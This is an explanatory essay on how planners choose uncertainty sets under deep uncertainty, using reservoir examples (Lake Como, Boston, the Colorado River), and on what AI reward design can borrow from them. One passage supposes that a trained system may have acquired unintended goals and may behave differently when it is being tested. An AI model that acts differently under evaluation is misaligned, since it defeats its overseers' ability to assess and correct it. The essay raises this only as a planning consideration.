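# How planners under deep uncertainty choose uncertainty sets, and what AI objective design can borrow

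## Deciding with a set of possibilities instead of probabilities

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a field of policy analysis for choices where nobody can supply probabilities that all the parties accept. Engineers and planners use its methods for reservoirs, flood defences and city water supplies, where a plan has to last for decades. They write down many possible futures, check how each plan performs in every one, and look for a plan that performs acceptably in all of them. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use a similar approach when they do not know exactly what a system should aim at. They draw up a set of candidate aims and look for behaviour that is acceptable under all of them. In both fields, how far the result can be trusted depends on how well the set was chosen.

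One of the cases in McPhail, Maier and colleagues' *Robustness Metrics* (2018) is Lake Como, a regulated lake in Italy. Its operator needs a rule for how much water to release and when. A fuller lake holds more water for a dry summer but has less room for a flood. The best rule depends on inflows over the coming decades. McPhail and colleagues see no way to settle on a single best guess of future conditions over horizons of 70 to 100 years.

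A developer who trains an AI system by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, faces a different unknown. The developer must supply a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the numbers should reflect what users want. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives three reasons this is hard. People know roughly what they like but struggle to say exactly how much they like it. The function needs a number for every state and action. People may also confuse how good a situation is in itself with the value of the situations it leads to. The lake's operator can at least measure the inflow over the years, whereas Regan and Boutilier regard the idea that anyone can observe a reward function as a convenient fiction outside very specific settings.

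### The terms

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. This definition goes back to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND. The definition in RAND's introduction to the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, has the same three parts. The part about value makes the comparison with AI possible. Planners mostly vary the physical and economic conditions, but Lempert and colleagues also want a plan to do reasonably well under the different parties' value systems. For an AI developer, disagreement or ignorance about value is the main problem.

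There are degrees of this ignorance. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of the field's decision rules, cite a reference work that separates two cases. In the first, people can list several plausible possibilities but cannot rank them by likelihood. In the second, they know only that they do not know. Methods that work with a set of possibilities need at least such a list.

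A future is one fully specified set of conditions under which a planner tests a plan, such as one sequence of yearly river flows. For Lempert and colleagues, it specifies how the system works as well as the outside conditions, so two futures can have the same rainfall but differ in how the river responds to it. An uncertainty set is the collection of possibilities over which a plan or an AI system has to perform acceptably. The term is standard in robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics for finding decisions that work across such a set.

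For the developer, the members of the set are candidate objectives. Each is one possible account of what the system's designers or users want, usually written as a reward function. The intended objective is the one those people actually want, and it may not be in the set.

Such a set gives an analyst a conditional guarantee: if the truth is in the set, performance is at least this good. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists as a basic assumption of robust optimisation that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the actual data fall within the set chosen beforehand. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) derives a similar guarantee for learned rewards. If the true reward is one of the candidates, then whatever choice the developer makes, the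 true loss cannot exceed the largest loss over those candidates.

When the truth lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies, but the plan may still succeed. Gorissen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the set contains only the central estimate of some continuously varying quantities. The truth will practically never equal that estimate exactly. Yet a limit that the plan just meets at that estimate will still hold half the time, provided that the errors are independent and symmetrical.

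### Three decision rules on one table

In this section, *a* is an option, *s* is a possibility, *U* is the uncertainty set, and *f(a, s)* is how well option *a* performs if *s* is true, where higher is better. For the planner, *a* is a release rule and *s* is a future. For the developer, *a* is a policy (a complete way of behaving), *s* is a candidate objective, and *f(a, s)* is the policy's reward under *s*.

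These numbers fill a table with options as rows and possibilities as columns. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018), the philosopher Casey Helgeson observes that the usual decision rules start from a finished table. Helgeson treats building the table as a separate task, where applied planners spend much of their effort and decision theory offers only limited advice.

The table below gives invented scores out of 100 for three release rules in four futures. Rule A releases water freely, rule C holds it back, and rule B lies between them. The planner begins with the first three futures and has not yet thought of the fourth.

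| Option | s1 (wet) | s2 (middling) | s3 (dry) | s4 (long drought) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 55 | 20 |
| C | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 |

McPhail and colleagues trace the worst-case rule to Abraham Wald, minimax regret to Leonard Savage and satisficing to Herbert Simon, all in work from the 1950s.

The worst-case rule, or maximin, gives each option its lowest score over the set and takes the option whose lowest score is highest:

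W(a, U) = the minimum of f(a, s) over all s in U. Choose the option with the largest W(a, U).

The lowest scores over the first three futures are 50 for A, 55 for B and 45 for C. The planner therefore chooses B, which guarantees a score of at least 55 in those futures.

Minimax regret starts from the shortfall of an option from the best option available in the same future:

regret(a, s) = the maximum of f(b, s) over all options b, minus f(a, s).
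MR(a, U) = the maximum of regret(a, s) over all s in U. Choose the option with the smallest MR(a, U).

The best available scores are 90, 65 and 55. A falls short of them by 0, 5 and 5, B by 20, 0 and 0, and C by 35, 15 and 10. The choice is now A, which is never more than 5 points below the best available score. Regan and Boutilier state the corresponding guarantee for reward functions. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ in expected value, whichever reward in the set is the true one.

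The satisficing score is the share of the set in which an option meets a stated goal *g*:

Sat(a, U) = the number of s in U with f(a, s) ≥ g, divided by the number of members of U.

If the goal is 52, B meets it in all three futures and scores 100%, while A scores 67% and C scores 33%. In real cases the goal has a physical meaning. For example, Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs in which the goal is a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year.

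The rules rank A and B differently because the worst-case rule compares options only by their scores in the dry future, where all three do worst. B scores 5 points more than A there, but 20 points less in the wet future. Regan and Boutilier object to this reliance on the worst case, which they find leads to conservative policies. Minimax regret penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward, so a reward under which every policy scores badly does not determine the choice by itself.

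Still, if a score below 52 means that taps run dry, those 5 points may be worth far more than the 20. McPhail and colleagues match the rule to the decision. A satisficing measure suits a hard requirement, such as meeting a city's water demand, and a regret measure suits a planner who also worries about paying for infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary.

### Adding a member to the set

Now the planner thinks of s4, a drought longer than any in the first three futures.

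| Rule | With s1 to s3 | With s1 to s4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | B, guarantee 55 | C, guarantee 40 |
| Minimax regret | A, maximum regret 5 | B, maximum regret 20 |
| Satisficing score, goal 52 | B, 100% | B, 75% |

Adding s4 changes the choice under two of the three rules. The lowest scores are now 10 for A, 20 for B and 40 for C, so C, which had been last on every measure, becomes the worst-case choice. The regrets in s4 are 30 for A, 20 for B and 0 for C. The maximum regrets are therefore 30, 20 and 35, and the choice under the regret rule moves from A to B. B still has the highest satisficing score, ahead of A at 50% and C at 25%, but it no longer meets the goal in every case.

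The choice depends on more than the set of possibilities. If the planner lowers the goal from 52 to 40, C becomes the only option that meets it in all four futures. Regret also depends on which options the planner compares. If the planner removes C, which minimax regret did not choose, the best available score in s4 drops from 40 to 20. A's maximum regret then falls to 10 while B's stays at 20, so the choice goes back to A. A regret guarantee therefore holds only for the options and possibilities the planner included.

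The fall in the worst-case guarantee from 55 to 40 illustrates a general rule. Suppose *V* contains every member of *U* and perhaps more, and the available options are the same.

1. The minimum over *V* covers every score that the minimum over *U* covers, so W(a, V) ≤ W(a, U) for every option *a*.
2. If a\* is the best choice over *V*, then W(a\*, V) ≤ W(a\*, U) ≤ the maximum of W(a, U) over all options, so the best guarantee over *V* cannot exceed the best guarantee over *U*.

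The same argument, with maxima in place of minima, shows that enlarging the set can never lower the best achievable maximum regret. It can either raise or lower the satisficing score. Adding a second wet future instead of s4 would have raised A's score from 67% to 75%.

This gives analysts an incentive to leave out inconvenient possibilities, since they can then report a higher guarantee. Readers can't detect the omission from the number alone. "At least 55" sounds better than "at least 40", but it covers fewer futures, and neither number means much unless the analyst also reports the set.

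Enlarging a set can also make a plan too cautious. Gorissen and colleagues discuss a set that covers the full range of every uncertain quantity, in every combination. This set gives the safest guarantee, but the plan sacrifices performance to guard against the unlikely case where all the quantities take their worst values together. Practitioners who find this too pessimistic trim the extreme combinations, for instance by limiting how many quantities may depart from their expected values at once. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) also warns that decisions based on very large sets can be too conservative for practical use.

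If the developer excludes no reward functions, the worst-case rule cannot distinguish a good policy from a terrible one. Lazzati and Metelli let rewards range between 0 and 1, so the full set includes the function that gives 0 to everything, and every policy has a worst-case score of 0. The developer therefore needs evidence that rules candidates out. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, each piece of feedback from people removes the reward functions that conflict with it. By the proof above, shrinking the set this way can only improve the guarantee or leave it unchanged, as long as the feedback is true. If the worst-case loss is still too large when the feedback runs out, the developer has to accept a weaker guarantee.

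When performance is expected reward, a developer can add every weighted average of the existing candidate reward functions to the set without changing the worst-case guarantee. A policy's score under a weighted average of two reward functions is the same weighted average of its two scores, so it can never be lower than both. The maximum regret doesn't change either. For the same reason, a set with thousands of reward functions may protect against no more than a handful of extreme ones would.

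### Three faults of a set

The simplest fault is a missing member, where the planner considers the right factors but leaves out a value or a combination of values, as with s4 at first. B appeared to guarantee 55 but would deliver only 20 in the long drought.

The set does not have to contain the exact truth. Lempert and colleagues hope for an ensemble wide enough that one of its futures will be close enough to whatever happens for designing robust policies. Suppose that *t* is the truth, *s* is a member of the set, and the chosen option does at most ε worse under *t* than under *s*. Then the option's performance under *t* is at least the level guaranteed across the set, minus ε. Closeness here depends on how the chosen option performs, so two river sequences that look alike on a chart may not be close if only one has a dry spell that empties the lake.

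A missing dimension is harder to notice. A dimension is missing when a factor that matters has the same value in every member of the set or is left out of the description. The simplified Boston study maps futures by two quantities, the change in mean annual precipitation and the rise in mean annual temperature. Two futures with the same annual means occupy the same point, even if dry years are clustered in one and spread out in the other. Widening the ranges of the two quantities would not distinguish these futures. The same problem arises in AI when no reward function in the set gives any weight to, say, the privacy of people who never use the system. A policy can then score very well under every reward function, but those scores are no evidence about its effect on privacy.

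Mogensen and Thorstad connect this with what philosophers and economists call unawareness, the failure to conceive of a possibility that bears on the decision. One possible remedy is robust decision making, a planning method that tests plans in very large numbers of simulated futures. *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* argues that these runs expose failure points people had overlooked and so bring former unknowns into the set. That seems right for surprising combinations of factors already in the model. But a simulation cannot vary a factor that nobody wrote into it, so somebody has to notice the omission first. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Lempert and colleagues as conceding that nobody can tell in advance which factors will prove relevant, and as expecting users to add new ones during the analysis.

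A set can also have the right dimensions and bounds but a misleading mix of members. If we add seven near-copies of the wet future to the first three futures, eight of the ten are wet. The worst-case rule and minimax regret give practically the same answers as before, because the extremes have not moved. But C's satisficing score rises from 33% to 80%, even though C still misses the goal in both of the futures that are not wet and we have learned nothing new about the climate. B still ranks first in this table with 100%, so the copies distort the reported score more than the choice, but a reader who took 80% as a measure of safety would be badly misled.

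However, a count of members works like a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that ranking options by the share of states in which they are satisfactory requires a measure over the states that behaves like a uniform probability distribution, which is the kind of thing deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. For sets whose members are themselves probability distributions, they consider the reply that perhaps no member is uniquely correct, so a measure over them is not a probability. They doubt that this reply works when the members are possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is true.

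For candidate objectives, the answer probably depends on what the set represents. If one candidate is the intended objective and the developer does not know which, the objection applies in full. If the candidates represent different people with different wishes, the share is closer to a count of votes, and the question becomes whether each person has a vote.

### Objectives people hold and goals a system may have acquired

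Developers may also be uncertain about a second kind of objective, the goals a system has after training, which may differ from what anyone intended. A developer could draw up a set of these possible goals too, and look for safeguards that work whichever of them the system has.

The table would look the same, but its columns would mean something else. When the columns are objectives that people may hold, a given policy behaves the same way in every column and only its score changes. With goals that the system may have acquired, the behaviour changes between columns, and the developer judges it by a separate standard. An acquired goal is therefore more like a future river flow than a candidate objective, although a system, unlike a river, may behave differently when it is being tested. The evidence also differs, because people can answer questions about what they want, while developers have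 to infer a system's acquired goals from its behaviour and internal workings.

The comparison with reservoir planning mainly concerns objectives that people may hold. Regan and Boutilier, like Lazzati and Metelli, build sets of such objectives from what people report, prefer or do.

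## Robust decision making and the ways planners set the bounds

The planner at the lake started with three futures and happened to think of a fourth. Robust decision making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, makes the search for such futures systematic. Analysts simulate plans in many futures, find where the plans fail, revise them and test them again. The set of futures can grow, but someone still has to decide its bounds.

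### The procedure

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated RDM on a very broad question: what should policymakers do now to secure both economic growth and a healthy environment over the twenty-first century? They wanted to show how the method works and made no policy recommendations. It goes roughly like this:

1. The analysts list the uncertainties outside the decision makers' control, the available actions, the relationships that link actions to outcomes, and the measures of success. In the demonstration, the uncertainties included growth rates, population and the resilience of the environment. There were four measures of success, which weighted rich and poor countries, and environmental and other goods, in different ways.
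2. They choose a sample of futures. Nobody could run every combination of uncertainties and relationships, so software generates a future whenever the analysts ask for one.
3. A computer simulates every option in every sampled future and scores the results. This fills in the table of options and futures, and it can take anything from hundreds to millions of runs.
4. The analysts look for futures in which a promising option has high regret. The computer searches for such futures, and people suggest surprises of their own.
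5. They revise the option, or devise a new one, to deal with the failures.
6. They add the new options and futures to the table and repeat the test, until the decision makers are willing to live with the failures that remain.

In the demonstration, no fixed strategy was robust. The analysts then tried strategies built around a near-term milestone and searched for the future in which one of these, No Increase, did worst. They next did the same for Safety Valve, a strategy that lets policymakers relax the milestone.

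When planners revise a plan, they often make it adaptive by specifying what to monitor and how to respond. Helgeson describes an adaptive plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, in which a rise of more than 10% in aircraft emissions there might trigger higher landing fees for the dirtier planes. To test such a plan, analysts need futures that unfold year by year, because the plan responds to events along the way. Many uncertainty sets lack such futures. *A history of futures*, a review of 60 years of Dutch water planning, found that almost all the scenarios described conditions at only two or three dates.

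RDM can't prove that one strategy beats another in every possible future, and Lempert and colleagues don't claim that it can. Lempert (2002), in *A New Decision Sciences for Complex Systems*, describes the reasoning as inductive, because analysts generalise from many computer experiments. When a search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on which futures the search covered. A worst-case guarantee calculated from a sample of futures can be too high for the full range but never too low, because adding futures can't raise it.

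### Agreeing on the plan before the forecast

A conventional analysis begins with a forecast. The parties agree on a model and on probabilities, and the analyst then works out which plan is best given both. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues observe in *Agreeing on robust decisions* (World Bank, 2014) that investment decisions are already difficult for groups with different priorities, and that deep uncertainty calls every supposedly optimal plan into question.

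Robust decision making (RDM) starts from the plan. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a region will become drier. If a plan works in both futures they expect, they can adopt it without settling the disagreement. Lempert and colleagues also think people accept an analysis more readily when its set of futures includes the one they expect, and that these people then have to face the futures others expect.

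Analysts can bring in probabilities at the end, when only a few uncertainties still matter, and ask how different those probabilities would have to be to change the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early RDM study by Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two. The combination came out ahead if high climate damage and departures from textbook economic assumptions about learning and returns to scale were both at least moderately probable. The parties could therefore argue about two rough probabilities instead of a complete forecast.

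Participants still have to agree on what goes into the set, and they may have reasons not to be candid. Lempert and colleagues report two complaints that Savage himself made about using minimax regret in groups. The weight of a view does not depend on how many people hold it, and participants can manipulate the result by misreporting how seriously they take a possibility. For example, a contractor who hopes to build a higher flood wall has a reason to insist that the set include higher floods. RDM moves part of the dispute from probabilities to bounds, so it is important to know where the bounds come from.

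### Where the bounds come from

Lempert and colleagues call a future plausible if no currently available information refutes it. Without a restriction like this, the set of futures would not support any conclusion about policy.

Planners managing a river usually start with the historical record. Everything in it has happened, so nobody can dismiss it as impossible. It also preserves real sequences, such as several dry years in a row. But a few decades of measurements may not include a rare drought, and the conditions during those decades may not last. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, Cai (2025) warns that future data could fall outside the historical range. Extrapolating the record doesn't solve this. The Dutch planners in *A history of futures* used more alternative futures over time, but these were still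 mostly extensions of trends, and none included surprises.

Reconstructions of the distant past lengthen the record. Tree rings, for example, tend to be narrower in dry years, so researchers can match them to measured river flows and then estimate the flows of earlier centuries. Planners on the Colorado River use such estimates alongside measured flows. A reconstruction can reveal a drought longer than any in the measured record, which is a strong reason to include one like it in the uncertainty set. However, reconstructions rely on a statistical relationship fitted to recent decades, and they can understate the extremes. They also describe a climate without today's greenhouse gas levels.

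To estimate the effects of those gases, planners use model projections. A model can represent causes that were absent from the record, but only if its builders include them. Cai reports that when researchers added five interacting climate tipping risks, including the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, to a standard model, the estimated cost to society of an additional unit of carbon emissions rose nearly eightfold. Several models with the same omission could agree closely and all be wrong.

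Planners can also misread a published range. One important unknown is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from doubling the carbon concentration in the atmosphere. Cai gives a best estimate of 3°C and a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C, where "likely" means a probability of 66%. A planner who uses this range as the bounds of an uncertainty set leaves out about a third of the probability, so a guarantee over that set will seem much safer than it is.

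Experts and stakeholders can supply factors that are missing from every model, and only they can supply disagreements about values, but their predictions are unreliable. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. Lempert and colleagues mention one who correctly foresaw business by electrical communication and another who expected three hours to be a long day's work. Nobody at the time could have known which to believe, which is a reason to include both views. People also favour stories about a single dramatic event over stories about slow change, so workshop participants may suggest a dam failure and overlook a reservoir that gradually fills with silt.

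Politics can also narrow a set. The United Nations' climate panel produced 40 emissions scenarios around 2000. Lempert and colleagues note that, because this was a consensus report, the panel did not design any of the scenarios to include a deeply unpleasant future. Such a set may still give climate scientists a useful range of emissions, but it would be a poor test of whether a plan can survive a social collapse.

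Helgeson points out that experts may set wider bounds for a factor they are less sure of, which tends to make that factor more important in explaining where a plan fails. Some philosophers would instead leave the most uncertain factors out of the description of the decision. That seems worse for a robustness claim, because the plan is then not tested against the things people know least about. But a factor may also look important only because someone gave it wide bounds, so it is worth rerunning the analysis with narrower ones.

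Physical limits, such as the conservation of matter or the capacity of a reservoir, are the most secure grounds for excluding a future. But these limits are often so wide that they exclude very little, and planners sometimes treat weaker claims in the same way. Lempert and colleagues mention both the conservation of matter and the judgement that economic growth is unlikely to average more than 4% a year over the century as information that can constrain a set. The growth judgement could turn out to be false, so readers should be able to tell it apart from a physical limit.

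Most studies mix these sources. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the study of carbon taxes and subsidies fixed the pre-industrial carbon concentration at 280 parts per million and took its range for the sensitivity of economic growth to energy costs, 0 to 0.1, from earlier research. A search algorithm then picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent the rest. To make the comparison manageable, the researchers varied only the five most important factors and held the others at their averages. An RDM analysis of this kind ends with a search of the full range for counterexamples, because a factor that looks unimportant on average may matter a great deal in an unusual combination.

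### Working backwards from failure

In decision scaling, planners start with a plan and a goal, then look for the conditions that would make the plan miss the goal. Helgeson explains it with the Boston study by Brown and colleagues, which began with the option of leaving the reservoirs as they are. They modelled how the reliability of the water supply depends on annual precipitation and temperature, then mapped where it falls below the 95% goal. The map covers changes in precipitation from a 10% decrease to a 30% increase, and warming of up to 7°C. A diagonal line separates the conditions that meet the goal from those that miss it, because more rain can make up for the extra water lost to evaporation and plants in a warmer climate.

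In the notation of the earlier tables, the failure region of option *a* is

F(a) = all possibilities s for which f(a, s) < g,

where *g* is the goal. The analyst can draw this region before anyone has decided on the uncertainty set *U*. Scientists then have a much narrower question to answer, namely whether plausible climates fall inside F(a). If the region lies far from anything they consider plausible, the exact bounds of *U* don't matter. If its edge runs through the plausible range, the parties know which bound deserves their attention.

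This saves effort but loses information. A supply with 90% reliability and one with 30% both appear as failures on the map, although the second is far worse for the city.

The map also depends on the plan. A line drawn for the existing reservoirs shows what matters for them, and Helgeson considers the objection that this favours the status quo over the alternatives. One reply is to redraw the map for each of the other options. Helgeson finds this hard to reconcile with the common view in decision theory that deliberation should settle on one final description of the problem before anyone compares the options. The reply looks good enough in practice, provided every option's map has the same axes and goal.

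Few public bodies seem to plan this way. *Lost in Projection*, a review of climate risk assessments, found that only two (8.3%) showed how to bring deep uncertainty into decisions. One was Gibraltar's, which based future action on the territory's vulnerability instead of the impacts expected under a single emissions scenario.

RDM uses failures in a similar way to judge whether a set is diverse enough. For Lempert and colleagues, the ideal set would contain every plausible future in which at least one candidate strategy fails by somebody's values. This demanding standard depends on the strategies and values under discussion, so a set that tests today's options thoroughly may miss the weaknesses of an option proposed later.

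### Extending a set and pruning it

Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to err on the side of including doubtful futures, because people can examine and remove one that turns out to be pivotal, but they won't examine a future that was never in the set. This advice suits an exploratory search better than a final choice by the worst-case rule, under which one impossible future can determine the decision.

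The team behind London's Thames Estuary 2100 flood defence plan faced deep uncertainty about how climate change, sea-level rise and storm surges would affect flood risk. *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation* reports that the team therefore commissioned a study to produce a range of plausible sea-level scenarios, and tested its measures against a wide range of futures. The planners extended the set to include a high-end scenario, with a rise well above what they thought likely.

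Ice sheets are a good reason to include a high-end scenario. Cai counts the disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet among the tipping risks, and notes that earlier generations of economic climate models often underrepresented unlikely but catastrophic events. Building for a high-end scenario immediately would be very expensive for London. But the Thames plan is adaptive, so the city can prepare for the high end mainly by keeping later options open and monitoring the sea level. Planners can choose a wider uncertainty set when they don't have to build for every scenario in it in advance.

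Cai lists four pathways of greenhouse gas concentrations that researchers often use to calibrate climate models, the highest of which is RCP8.5. The designers of the newest round of climate scenarios pruned the range by leaving out emissions as high as those of RCP8.5 and its successor, because they judged such emissions implausible given cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends.

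These are reasons to exclude a level of emissions, not a level of warming. Long-run warming roughly equals climate sensitivity multiplied by the number of times the carbon dioxide concentration has doubled. If the sensitivity is 3°C, reaching 6°C of warming takes two doublings, from 280 to 1,120 parts per million. If the sensitivity is 4°C, it takes one and a half doublings, to about 790 parts per million. A water planner who removes the highest emissions pathway should therefore keep futures that combine lower emissions with a more sensitive climate. The planner should also record and date the reasons for removing the pathway, because they concern prices and policies that can change.

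Planners sometimes exclude futures when they score a plan. Helgeson describes a study of four reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin that simulated operating rules with 1,000 sequences of inflows. In one version, the researchers judged each rule by its tenth-worst result on each of hydropower, irrigation supply and flood protection, so the nine worst results on each measure did not affect the score. This may be a sensible guard against freak simulations, but a reader told only that the rules were "tested in 1,000 futures" would not know about it.

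### Why prefer a plan that is good enough?

All this assumes that a plan with acceptable results across a set is worth choosing over the plan that looks best on the most likely forecast. Mogensen and Thorstad call the rule behind this robust satisficing, and the case they make for it goes roughly as follows:

1. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence leaves many assignments of probability open.
2. The best plan under one of these assignments may do badly under others, or even be catastrophic.
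3. It is unwise to let one assignment, or a few extreme ones, decide the matter when most of the others favour a different plan.
4. We should therefore judge a plan by how much of the set it does well in.
5. "Doing well" should mean being good enough, not being the best.
6. So we should prefer the plan that is good enough in the largest part of the set.

The philosopher John Broome would reject the third premise. He accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities of climate change's effects, but recommends making a best guess and choosing the plan with the highest expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad find it intuitively unwise to optimise for a guess when other probability assignments that fit the evidence equally well predict disaster. The premise also counts against the worst-case rule. If two policies perform equally badly in the extreme cases but one performs much better in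 all the moderate ones, the rule treats them as equal, which seems wrong.

The fourth premise requires a way to measure parts of the set, which revives the suspicion that a count of members is really a probability. For a set of probability assignments, the objection goes back to Savage. Let p₁ to pₙ be the assignments, and give each a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding to 1. Then the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ(E) is a single probability for any event E. If the weights express how likely each assignment is to be correct, the planner has a unique forecast and could maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad can answer this only if no assignment is uniquely correct, but they admit that planners often speak of "unknown" probabilities, as if there were a correct one to find.

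They support the fifth premise with an analogy to voting, in which the assignments are the voters. Suppose that a mix of taxes and subsidies is best under 60% of the assignments and a tax alone is best under the other 40%. If each assignment votes for its best plan, the mix wins. But if the mix is split into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, the 60% may divide evenly between them, and the tax wins by 40 to 30 to 30 even though it hasn't changed. If each assignment instead approves every plan that is good enough, both versions can keep the full 60%. This matters because there is no natural way to count plans. An engineer can present one reservoir as a single option or as ten options with slightly different heights.

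The argument works only if "good enough" is a fixed level, whereas RDM usually defines it by regret, which depends on the other options. Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision makers want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to protection against vote-splitting. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, so avoiding catastrophe calls for a fixed standard.

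They seem to be right about hard requirements, but a fixed standard doesn't measure how badly a rule fails. With a goal of 52, all three release rules in the earlier table fail in the long drought. The satisficing score therefore doesn't reflect the difference between rule C, which scores 40 there, and rule A, which scores 10, though that difference would matter to people living through the drought. Reporting the size of the failures alongside the share of successes would help.

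Another worry is that a planner might settle for a good-enough plan when a better one is available with no added downside. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that being good enough across the set can be necessary without being sufficient, so the planner can still discard any plan that another beats everywhere in the set. They have no such answer to the objection they consider the strongest obstacle to combining robustness with satisficing. This objection is that approving every acceptable plan may be better than voting for one favourite, but other voting methods, which need no threshold, might be better still. Their argument therefore supports looking across the whole set more strongly than it supports settling for "good enough".

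Lempert and other RDM researchers have written that RDM must be tested to see whether it improves decisions, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the results of plans for the distant future are not yet in. Evidence that conventional forecasting fails doesn't show that RDM is the best replacement. The preference for robustness also depends on what people want. Lempert and colleagues accept that an entrepreneur willing to risk much for great wealth may care most about the few futures with huge gains.

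The six steps also assume that planners have already chosen the uncertainty set. Helgeson suggests that as uncertainty deepens, more of the difficulty lies in structuring the decision, and no decision rule can make up for a drought that planners left out of the set.

Mogensen and Thorstad discuss only uncertainty about facts. They set aside robustness to different value systems, although RDM's definition of a robust strategy includes it. Anyone who applies the argument to candidate objectives has to defend the third and fourth steps again. A future that is unlikely under most forecasts may deserve little influence on a plan, but it is much less obvious that a person's wishes deserve little influence because few others share them.

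## The Colorado River set of 400 streamflow sequences

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. Most of its storage is in two reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, with Mead downstream of Powell. The rules for operating them date from 2007 and expire in 2026. The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, used deep uncertainty methods to compare possible new rules and published a detailed account of how it built its uncertainty set.

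The Bureau of Reclamation previously relied on probabilistic projections. It concedes that those projections did not convey the real risks and contributed to insufficient protection against the drought that began in 2000. The concession appears in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the summary of its final environmental impact statement, which is a document US agencies use to compare options before a major decision. The draft statement came out in January 2026 and the final version in July.

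Planners measure the river's flow in acre-feet. An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers one acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic metres. The flows below are natural flows at Lees Ferry, just downstream of Lake Powell. Natural flows are estimates of what the river would carry if nobody upstream stored or diverted water. They averaged 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024, but only 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024.

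### Five sources of sequences

The set contains 400 streamflow sequences, each running from 2027 to 2060. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), an appendix to the draft, describes five groups.

| Group | Sequences used | Where the flows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | 36 | Measured flows, 1988 to 2023 |
| CMIP5-LOCA | 64 | Climate model projections |
| Drying with Variability | 100 | Measured flows, with a downward trend and wider swings |
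| Paleo Drought Resampled | 50 of 100 | Tree-ring estimates for a drought from 1576 to 1600 |
| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | 150 of 5,600 | Older climate model projections, arranged in wet and dry spells taken from tree rings |

For the Stress Test group, the agency starts each sequence at a different year of the measured record and returns to the first year when the record ends. The 36-year record gives 36 sequences. Each lasts 34 years and leaves out only two of the measured years, so all 36 have nearly the same long-run average. They differ in when the dry years arrive, which matters a great deal if the reservoirs start out low.

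The CMIP5-LOCA group is named after CMIP5, a round of an international climate model comparison, and LOCA, a method for adding local detail. Half of its sequences assume RCP8.5, the high emissions pathway that the newest climate scenarios leave out, and half assume a lower pathway.

Researchers at Utah State University helped create the Drying with Variability group after finding that none of the agency's existing groups of sequences combined a long-term decline in flow with year-to-year swings at least as large as today's. Operators can adjust to a slow, steady decline by reducing deliveries a little at a time. Large swings around a falling average are more dangerous because several very dry years may come close together when the reservoirs are already low.

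To fill the gap, the researchers resampled measured flows from 1931 to 2020 and arranged them in wet and dry spells inferred from tree rings. They added a downward trend based on the effect of rising temperatures on how much rain and snow reaches the river. Then they widened the swings in flow, because several generations of climate models indicate that precipitation could become more variable. The median flow in this group falls from 13.4 million acre-feet a year before 2040 to 12.1 million in the 2050s.

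### Picking sequences unlike those already chosen

The first three groups supply 200 sequences. The agency chose the other 200 with the Kennard-Stone algorithm, a method from 1969 for selecting data points that differ as much as possible from the ones already selected. It treats each sequence as a point described by 13 statistics, including the driest single year, the average of the wettest ten years and the average over three decades. The algorithm then works as follows:

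1. Measure how far each candidate is from the sequences already chosen.
2. Add the candidate that is farthest away.
3. Measure the distances again, counting the new sequence as chosen, and repeat until there are enough.

In the standard version, a candidate's distance is its distance to the nearest chosen point. If *S* is the chosen group and *d(c, s)* is the distance between a candidate *c* and a chosen point *s*, the algorithm picks the *c* with the largest value of

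D(c, S) = the minimum of d(c, s) over all s in S.

The agency writes only of maximising the distance from all the chosen points, which leaves this detail open.

In this invented example, each sequence has two statistics, its average flow and the flow in its driest year, both in millions of acre-feet. We have already chosen P (12, 6) and Q (14, 8) and want two more.

| Candidate | Average, driest year | Distance to nearest chosen point | After choosing B |
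|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| B | 9, 4 | 3.6 | chosen |
| C | 10, 4 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| D | 16, 9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

B is farthest from P and Q, so the algorithm picks it first. C was the next farthest, but it closely resembles B, so its distance drops to 1.0 once B is in the group. The algorithm therefore picks D next. It leaves out A, which lies halfway between P and Q and would add little.

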